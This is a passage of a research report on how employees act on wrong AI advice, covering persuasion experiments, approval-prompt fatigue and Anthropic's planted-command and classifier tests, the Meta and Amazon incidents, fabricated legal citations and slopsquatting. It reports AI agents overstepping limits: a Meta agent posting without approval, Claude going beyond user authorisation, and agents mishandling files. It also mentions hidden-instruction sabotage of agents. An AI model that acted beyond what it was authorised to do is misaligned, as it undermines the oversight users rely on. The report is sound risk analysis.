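The order never to back down probably made the model more persuasive than an honest assistant would be. Even with that order, it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer. It conceded most often when it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five (the correct answer is day nine). Among people who initially disagreed with the model, it persuaded 8% when it conceded and 71% when it did not. An assistant without such an order would presumably concede more often, but this helps only users who push back, and participants openly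 disagreed with their advisor in just 31% of conversations.

The results for human advisors in the fourth experiment support the opposite conclusion. In the final conversation, advisors arguing for a wrong answer persuaded 33% of people. The rate was 43% when the advisor had earlier chosen that wrong answer themselves, and 26% when the advisor had chosen the right one. These groups were small, but a sincere mistake may be more convincing than a lie. GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when it wasn't told to do otherwise, so it may have been in the same position as the insincere advisors. A model might therefore argue more convincingly for its ordinary errors than for wrong answers it has been told to defend.

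Ordinary advice may also contain persuasion that nobody requested. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models for what the title describes, persuasive techniques that appear in everyday conversations where they are not needed. They argue that research on deliberate attempts to convince people misses these techniques.

### Mistakes that a model made by itself

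Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a model's own mistakes as the wrong advice. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People seldom write about such details online. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was instructed only to answer briefly, and its answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

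When people had no AI and nothing to gain or lose, they declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined between 1% and 6%. In the one experiment that measured confidence under these conditions, it rose from 30 to 76 on a hundred-point scale.

In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Participants who saw no AI answers got 27% of the questions right and 38% wrong, and left 35% unanswered. Those who saw the AI's answers got 7% right and 92% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered, and the other 20 from questions they would have got right.

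The 34 points suggest that wrong AI advice can remove a colleague's check as well as introduce an error. An engineer who doesn't know how to share a folder will probably ask a colleague, but one who already has an answer from the assistant has less reason to.

The model did little to persuade people. It gave a brief answer, with no flattery, rapport or reply to objections, and in the last experiment people hadn't even asked for it. These results look more like automation bias than the effect of a pretexting call. Persuasion seems to matter most when someone already believes something else, which may explain why hints had a weak effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Those hints contradicted answers that people were sure of, whereas few people are sure what colour a cartoon turtle is.

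Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the model cannot have been sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and someone who has no idea of the answer and faces no penalty for a wrong guess loses nothing by copying the model's answer.

The researchers also tested a penalty for errors. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. In the last experiment, this raised the share of questions that people with AI left unanswered from 1% to 7%, and the share they got right from 7% to 14%. They still lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while people with the same incentives but no AI lost less than one cent. Payment without feedback therefore helped only a little, which suggests that feedback may have caused much of the improvement that Shaw and Nave found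 when they combined the two.

The film questions don't measure how often assistants make mistakes, because the researchers chose them to produce errors. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered them correctly, but every model tested failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people are as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. People would probably trust a reliable assistant at least as much.

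### Confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of a confident tone by changing only a few words of the text. Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in most of the explanations, then made some sound hesitant with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and others sound certain with phrases such as "without doubt".

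Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone did not measurably change how much they agreed with the AI's verdict or said they trusted it. Asking employees whether they trust an assistant could therefore miss the effect of tone on how often they report errors.

The percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, rather than specifically worse at finding real ones. Still, this is some of the best evidence that wrong AI advice and pretexting share a mechanism, because the confident words gave no information about whether the explanation was correct. If people followed models only because they were busy or had learned that models are reliable, a few adverbs should have made no difference.

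People were worst at noticing omissions. They reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none. The advice to the insurer's engineer arguably left out something necessary too, because it didn't mention who else could open the folder.

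A system's stated certainty seems to have less effect on how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received advice without an explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.7 when it was low. Their confidence differed about as little between correct and incorrect advice.

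Inconsistent explanations are a visible warning sign, but they may not lead people to the right answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with an assistant called Theta. People got 67% of the questions right when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Inconsistent explanations made people less confident in their answers but had no reliable effect on how many they got right.

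### Wrong answers in project work

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes how software engineering students used AI in their own projects, where the errors were the model's own. These projects are closer to the case of the insurer's shared folder than film trivia and logic puzzles are. One student used AI to program a database and other parts that the student had never built. The AI "started changing a ton of things at once", and the student found it hard to tell whether it was on the right track.

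Some students who got stuck relied on AI even more. They said they felt ashamed of depending on it instead of their own knowledge, and frustrated when it was confidently wrong, which some compared to gaslighting. The researchers think these feelings gave the students less reason to stop relying on it.

Accounts like these cannot show how common the problem is, and a student's project seldom puts customer data at risk. But they do show how accepting one change can make the next harder to judge, because a student who accepts a change without understanding it then understands the program a little less. The experiments could not show this because each question was separate from the last, so accepting one wrong answer did not make the next harder to judge.

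## How carefully people review what an AI agent asks them to approve

An agent usually can't continue until someone answers its approval prompt, whereas an employee can leave a phishing email unopened. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

A researcher can test whether people read approval prompts by replacing one with a dangerous command and recording who approves it. This is the closest existing equivalent of a phishing simulation for AI requests, because the person answering doesn't know that the researcher has deliberately made the request harmful as a test. It also avoids one weakness of phishing simulations, which many employees pass only because they never open the email.

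### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes such rates largely to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many routine prompts.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests, because most requests are safe. Suppose users should refuse ten requests in every thousand. Someone who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99%, more than Claude Code's users did, while someone who refuses 3% at random without reading will approve 97% and probably let all ten harmful requests through. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because a better model may make fewer unreasonable requests.

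Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so they are willing to tell it no. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many individual commands they should have refused.

Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review each command. About 62% of users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

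### The planted-command test

For its test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a "clearly dangerous command" replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

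The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a second model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of the table can be calculated from the company's figures for how often the testers and the classifier disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
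| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they did worse on the commands where a second reviewer would have been most useful.

This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% approval rate, because refusing was the right answer every time. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind (3%).

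However, fatigue during the session explains few of the failures. If the testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved more than 870. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "yes", and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs. Fatigue may not even account for the whole decline, because people who click quickly could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

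The checking rule shows how little protection such a review offers. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and each review takes five seconds. If a review has a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, it is worthwhile only if that command would cause a loss of more than about ten hours. At 5%, the loss would have to exceed about 28 hours. Spending longer on each review might catch far more dangerous commands.

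### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the test to justify making automatic review by the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, which it did a week later. The company was comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace, and a different set of commands might have produced a smaller gap.

The test also didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe actions, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's March figures, an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. These cases resemble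 wrong AI advice more than an obviously dangerous planted command does. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

Anthropic's other comparison is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

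It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The article calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". Someone who can't read a shell command may approve it for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Willison accepts that asking people for constant approval doesn't keep them safe, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

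The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the result. People should be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, but less careful when the project is disposable. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 82% of software practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers would catch in their own company's systems.

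### A more favourable independent test

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

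Participants who had to approve each action evidently read the prompts. They blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They approved a phone call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants answered at most 18 prompts. They also met an unauthorised action every two or three prompts, which rewarded attention, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's unauthorised actions also didn't have to be dangerous, and one only added $12 of travel insurance.

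Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for the participants. They approved 46% of the unauthorised ones, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. A third group set their own rules beforehand, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67% of the unauthorised actions that reached them.

If repetition were the main problem, both groups should have refused more. But eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, so the experiment doesn't rule it out in a working day with hundreds. The third group's result is hard to interpret, because Yan recruited some of its members later and they saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Setting those rules may also have made them feel protected, as the training page may have done for employees in the experiment by Lain and colleagues.

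### What developers say and do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

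If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read their prompts carefully, they would probably have refused far more than 14% of clearly dangerous commands. These were different people, but the gap resembles the one at Twente, where staff predicted much more resistance to strangers than they showed.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in real projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This suggests that they became less careful, but the agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. Reviews also took longer, which would be surprising if people had stopped reading, although a growing backlog could explain the delay.

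A smaller experiment recorded the eye movements of 32 people as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-written (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). They looked at the labelled code longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Time spent on a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

Some people may also be changing how they supervise an agent. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Watching for problems could be a better use of limited attention than reading every approval prompt, if the problems are visible before they do harm.

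*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. People presumably report disasters more often than uneventful sessions, so we can't tell from these figures how common either problem is.

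Even a rested, attentive engineer may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, the command that opens a shared folder looks the same whether the folder contains lunch menus or customers' claims.

### Habituation or persuasion

Habituation means responding less to something because it has become familiar. Security researchers saw it long before AI agents, in people who clicked through browser warnings and accepted consent notices without reading them. A 2013 study found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, according to a summary by tianpan.co (2026). Not all of those clicks were mistakes, since a warning can appear on a harmless site. The design of a warning also strongly affects how people respond.

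Unlike Dana, an employee who approves a command without reading it hasn't accepted a false story. Users refuse only 3% of approval prompts, which are short and contain little to persuade anyone, but they refuse 39% of plans, where Claude has much more room to explain why they should approve. This difference fits habituation better than persuasion, though it isn't decisive, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

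Phishing is therefore a better comparison for routine approvals than pretexting, because some phishing victims also click out of habit, as Vishwanath's model allows.

Persuasion seems to matter more when an agent asks for a judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

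Both options were reasonable, so choosing the agent's was not overreliance. Analysts who repeated its arguments weren't necessarily convinced by them, since they may have gone along with the agent and borrowed its reasons afterwards. Still, they had to make a choice and defend it, which is very different from clicking through dozens of approval prompts a day.

The insurer's engineer could face both problems in the same task. The agent might argue that an open link is the simplest way to share the folder, then ask permission to run the command that creates it. If the engineer has accepted the argument, reading the prompt carefully may not help, because the command does what the engineer agreed to.

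## Workplace incidents in which someone acted on wrong AI advice

In March 2026, news outlets reported serious incidents at Meta and Amazon in which an employee followed wrong AI advice. Both look much like the case of the insurer's engineer. They involved real work and consequences, which most of the experiments lacked, but the public knows about them only through leaked documents and company statements.

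### An answer on Meta's internal forum

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. This account comes from The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. The employee who asked acted on the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* describes a "domino effect" that gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to use. For almost two hours, they could see sensitive data about the company and its users.

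Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled. A spokesperson also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The order of events and the incident's "Sev 1" rating, the second-highest on Meta's scale, come from press reports. An employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe, according to Privacy Guides, so the wrong answer was probably not the only reason so much data became accessible.

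The agent's post exposed nothing until someone followed its advice, though several headlines called the agent "rogue" because it posted without approval. Asking for approval would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error. But the tests of approval prompts suggest that many people would have clicked "yes", and the engineer may have known no more about the subject than the person who had asked the question.

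In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent "just needed a human to trust its output" and calls this a very different threat from the one most organisations plan for. The risk is new in software, but the caller who phoned Dana also had no access to the insurer's systems and needed only her trust.

Meta pointed out that a human could also give wrong advice, but that doesn't show the risks are equal. A colleague who is unsure may say so or not reply, and regular readers learn whose answers to trust, but an agent can answer every question in the same assured style. To compare the risks, Meta would need to know how often people and agents are wrong, and how often employees act on wrong advice from each.

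### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

The Amazon case began with an outdated internal wiki page. An AI tool drew inaccurate advice from it, an engineer followed the advice, and the resulting error affected more of the company's retail systems than it should have. Amazon gave this account in a statement disputing a Financial Times story.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. According to its article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Citing the newspaper's reporting, Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

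Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused several outages, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, although the Financial Times had reported that the briefing note required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by their juniors.

Apart from the dispute over approvals, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages within about a week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for example when an engineer types a command that an assistant recommended. Amazon's correction therefore does not show how many earlier incidents involved wrong AI advice.

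It also doesn't identify which outage followed from the advice. The best-known outage stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. Roytburg's headline links the website's crashes to the "inaccurate advice", but Amazon had attributed that outage to a faulty software deployment, so the six hours shouldn't be cited as an effect of following an AI tool.

The oddest part of Amazon's statement is its claim that the cause of the one AI-related incident "was unrelated to AI". Amazon blames its systems for letting a "user error" have too broad an impact. The claim is consistent with the rest of the account only if "cause" means the reason the error spread. The engineer presumably wouldn't have made the error without the AI's advice, and better safeguards would have limited the damage, so the advice and the weak safeguards both contributed. A company whose employee fell for a phishing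 email might reasonably blame the account's excessive permissions, but it would be unlikely to call the incident unrelated to phishing.

Meta's remark about human advice applies here too, since an engineer who read the old wiki page directly could have made the same mistake. But wiki pages usually show when they were last edited, which gives readers a reason to doubt old ones. A tool that restates the page in new, confident prose can leave out that date.

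### How closely the two cases match a pretexting attack

| Feature of a pretexting attack | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted channel | Matches: an internal forum | Matches: a tool that used the company's own wiki |
| Plausible fix | Matches: an answer to the employee's question | Matches: advice based on a real page |
| Privileged employee | Matches: the employee's action opened access to data | Matches: the engineer's error could disrupt the shop |
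| No second check | Matches: no one approved the post | Probably matches: no check contained the error |
| False identity | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| Chosen victim | No: the employee had asked for help | No sign of one |
| Someone waiting to profit | No sign of one | No sign of one |

An employee given wrong AI advice faces the same situation as the target of a social engineering attack, except that nobody is trying to exploit the employee. This difference affects the harm. An attacker who had talked a Meta employee into opening those systems would have started copying data at once, but the engineers who gained access by accident had no plan to use it and may not have noticed.

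Meta's case also resembles reverse social engineering, in which the victim asks for help and the attacker provides it. But the employee had hoped for an answer from colleagues, according to ITPro, and instead got one from an agent that nobody had told to post.

These matches are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because an engineer who followed a colleague's bad tip would match the same four features. The reports also don't describe what either engineer was thinking. Each may have been persuaded, too busy to check, or used to the tool being right. The coverage describes the consequences in more detail than the advice, so it is hard to judge whether a reasonable check would have revealed either mistake, and therefore whether each case was overreliance or bad luck.

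### Court cases that never happened

Courts have left a much fuller public record of wrong AI advice than technology companies have. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

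A fabricated citation is the clearest example of overreliance, because anyone can quickly look up the case and will almost certainly find the error. Lawyers still skip this check, even though they can lose the client's case and their own reputation. In a $21 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

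Some people who acted on wrong AI advice may not have meant to consult an AI. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Lawyers have used internet search for decades, and most learned to trust it when it returned only pages that somebody had written.

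Knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI use policy and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Vishwanath's model would predict this behavior from someone who understands a danger but works by habit. However, one such case is little evidence of how well the training worked, since nobody reports the errors that the firm's other employees caught.

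The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though some recent decisions may not be in the database yet. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity makes it seem, saying "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

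Part of the fall could come from errors becoming harder to see. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that a court had since set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, and looking up the citation won't reveal them. A judge who notices one may have no reason to suspect an AI, and then the error would never enter Charlotin's database.

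A model can still give wrong advice when it works from real documents, as in the case of Amazon's wiki. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved sources before answering. Those rates are too old to describe current tools.

### A customer and an airline's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights at the normal price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months trying to get it.

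The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

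Moffatt had also phoned the airline before travelling, which is close to out-of-band verification. But the call was about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Someone who suspects a fraudulent caller knows to check whether the caller is genuine, but a person with wrong AI advice has to guess which part of it to ask about.

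The tribunal found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another, and Air Canada could not explain why they should have to check one part against another. On this view, Moffatt was misled but did not rely too much on the chatbot, even though the correct rule was one click away. Courts expect much more of lawyers, who must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The engineers at Meta and Amazon fall between these two cases. Like Moffatt, they used a channel the organisation had given them, but an employer can expect an engineer to know more about its systems than a customer does.

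*Moffatt* is better evidence about trust in official channels than about language models, because the chatbot may have been a much simpler program. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing a package takes one command. AI models that help with programming often suggest that command, but sometimes the package they name doesn't exist.

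This usually does little harm. The registry has nothing under that name, so the installation fails and the programmer learns at once that the advice was wrong. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If an outsider has uploaded malicious code under that name, the installation succeeds and the code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

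Slopsquatting is a boundary case because the model recommends a nonexistent package by mistake, but an attacker deliberately makes that mistake dangerous. The attacker never contacts the victim or invents a story, and only has to predict the plausible package name the assistant will recommend and register it. Registering the name also removes the error message that would have exposed the mistake.

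The first large measurement, by Spracklen and others, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package names that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, at 4.8%, was no longer far behind the commercial ones. The best newer model did about as well as the best from 2024, so two years of progress had done little to reduce this error among commercial models.

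All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach customers of four AI companies. Churilov estimates that searching for such names would cost an attacker about $1,160.

So far, few attackers seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Churilov accidentally left a list of invented names public for six months. About 1% of them gained a registered package in that time, as did about 1% of the invented names that nobody had published. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented ones, only four or five package mentions in 10,000 would point to a name that someone had since registered, and not all of those packages would be malicious. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed, and someone registered another with malware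 after the experiment.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a more alarming figure for models that run on a programmer's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations as invented, and about half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI as what the paper calls squats or low-quality lookalikes. The classifier flagged these because their descriptions looked suspicious, but they aren't necessarily malicious. The existing names that the paper lists drew 67 flags, 36 of them for "pil". Python programs load the popular image package Pillow under the name PIL, so the models had probably confused the two names. Churilov found a similar problem in earlier versions of the other study, and correcting the method lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Still, a programmer who follows a model's recommendation to install "pil" gets whatever is registered under that exact name.

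### What case reports leave out

No one counts the times an employee spotted wrong AI advice and ignored it, so case reports can show that people sometimes act on such advice at work, but not how often they do so or how likely any one employee is to do it. Suppose one company's staff receive 1,000 pieces of dangerous advice and catch 99% of them, while another's receive ten and catch none. Both companies will have ten incidents, although the first has a worse tool and staff who are much better at catching its mistakes.

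The legal cases are numerous partly because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, and judges who find a false one often say so in a published decision. Hardly anyone checks or publicly reports on an engineer's change to a shared folder in this way, and Zeltser points out that the logs of such a change seldom record the assistant's involvement. A comparison of reported cases would therefore make lawyers look far more careless than engineers even if both made the same number of mistakes.

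Even within the law, the total depends on what the compiler includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October by counting suspected as well as confirmed cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Charlotin includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use, and calls this a judgement call.

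Some entries in AI incident trackers are doubtful. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the section. The court did not decide where they came from, but one tracker listed the case, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Such mistakes may be fairly rare in the larger databases. When Stanford CIS went through 117 entries for American lawyers from Charlotin's database in 2025, it removed only three, because two concerned people without lawyers and one was a duplicate.

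Press coverage favours large companies and dramatic stories, and a single report can look like many. Engadget, The Decoder, ITPro and Privacy Guides all drew on The Information for their accounts of the Meta incident, and the retellings introduced small errors. One says the exposure lasted "almost two hours" and another says "over two hours". The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in a public incident database, has a machine-written explanation that refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw is a separate product that Meta's in-house tool resembles. All five accounts trace back to the same leak, so they are not independent confirmation of the incident.

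The people who know most about an incident also have an interest in how it is described. A company that sells or promotes AI tools has reason to call a mistake "user error", as Amazon did, while a company facing a customer's claim may prefer to blame the tool, as Air Canada did. Employees may blame the assistant to avoid seeming careless, or take the blame themselves if their employer forbids using it. Vendors of AI security products, who often comment on these incidents, benefit when the tool looks dangerous.

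## Which employees and workflows are most exposed

A company can't use incident reports to predict where wrong AI advice will do damage next, so it has to rely on experiments and surveys. The table gives a prediction for each of eight factors. Exposure here means both the chance that someone acts on a wrong suggestion and the damage that follows. Privileges are the actions a computer system allows a particular person to take, such as changing permissions or releasing payments.

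| Factor | Phishing studies | AI studies | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the current task | Lures that imitated routine work drew many clicks, and personalised emails seemed less suspicious | The main experiments did not vary it | Closer fit, more exposure | Moderate |
| Trust in the source | Emails from credible senders seemed less suspicious | People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers and noticed fewer problems | More trust, more exposure | Moderate to high |
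| Need for cognition | People with low scores were slightly more likely to believe scams | People with low scores were easier to persuade | Higher score, slightly less exposure | Moderate |
| Expertise | Mixed results | Self-rated expertise gave no measurable protection | Protects only against errors the expert can recognise | Low |
| Workload and time pressure | A time limit made people slightly worse at spotting fake emails | A time limit did not make people follow more wrong answers, but strained workers reported more careless use | More pressure, more exposure | Low to moderate |
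| Speed of feedback | Training pages shown right after a click helped little | Seeing the correct answers made people much less willing to follow a bad advisor | Slower feedback, more exposure | Moderate to high |
| Privileges held | Click rates do not measure them | The main experiments did not vary them | More privileges, more damage per mistake | High for damage, low for behaviour |
| A second reviewer | One employee's report can protect many others | Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they reviewed | Less exposure, if the reviewer is independent and can judge the request | Moderate |

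### Trust and expertise

The prediction about trust has the most support of those about people. Shaw and Nave linked trust in AI to following a chatbot's wrong answers, but they measured trust only afterwards. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured it first. Its 303 participants then did realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly sabotaged, for example by hiding instructions in a job applicant's CV. Participants who noticed something wrong had rated their trust in AI at 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed nothing. The difference is small, and the study tested deliberate sabotage rather than ordinary AI errors. But because participants rated their trust before the tasks, they can't have reported high trust to justify how they had handled them.

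In a large survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, employees who trusted AI more at work reported examining its output less critically, once the analysis controlled for their AI literacy and other factors (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*).

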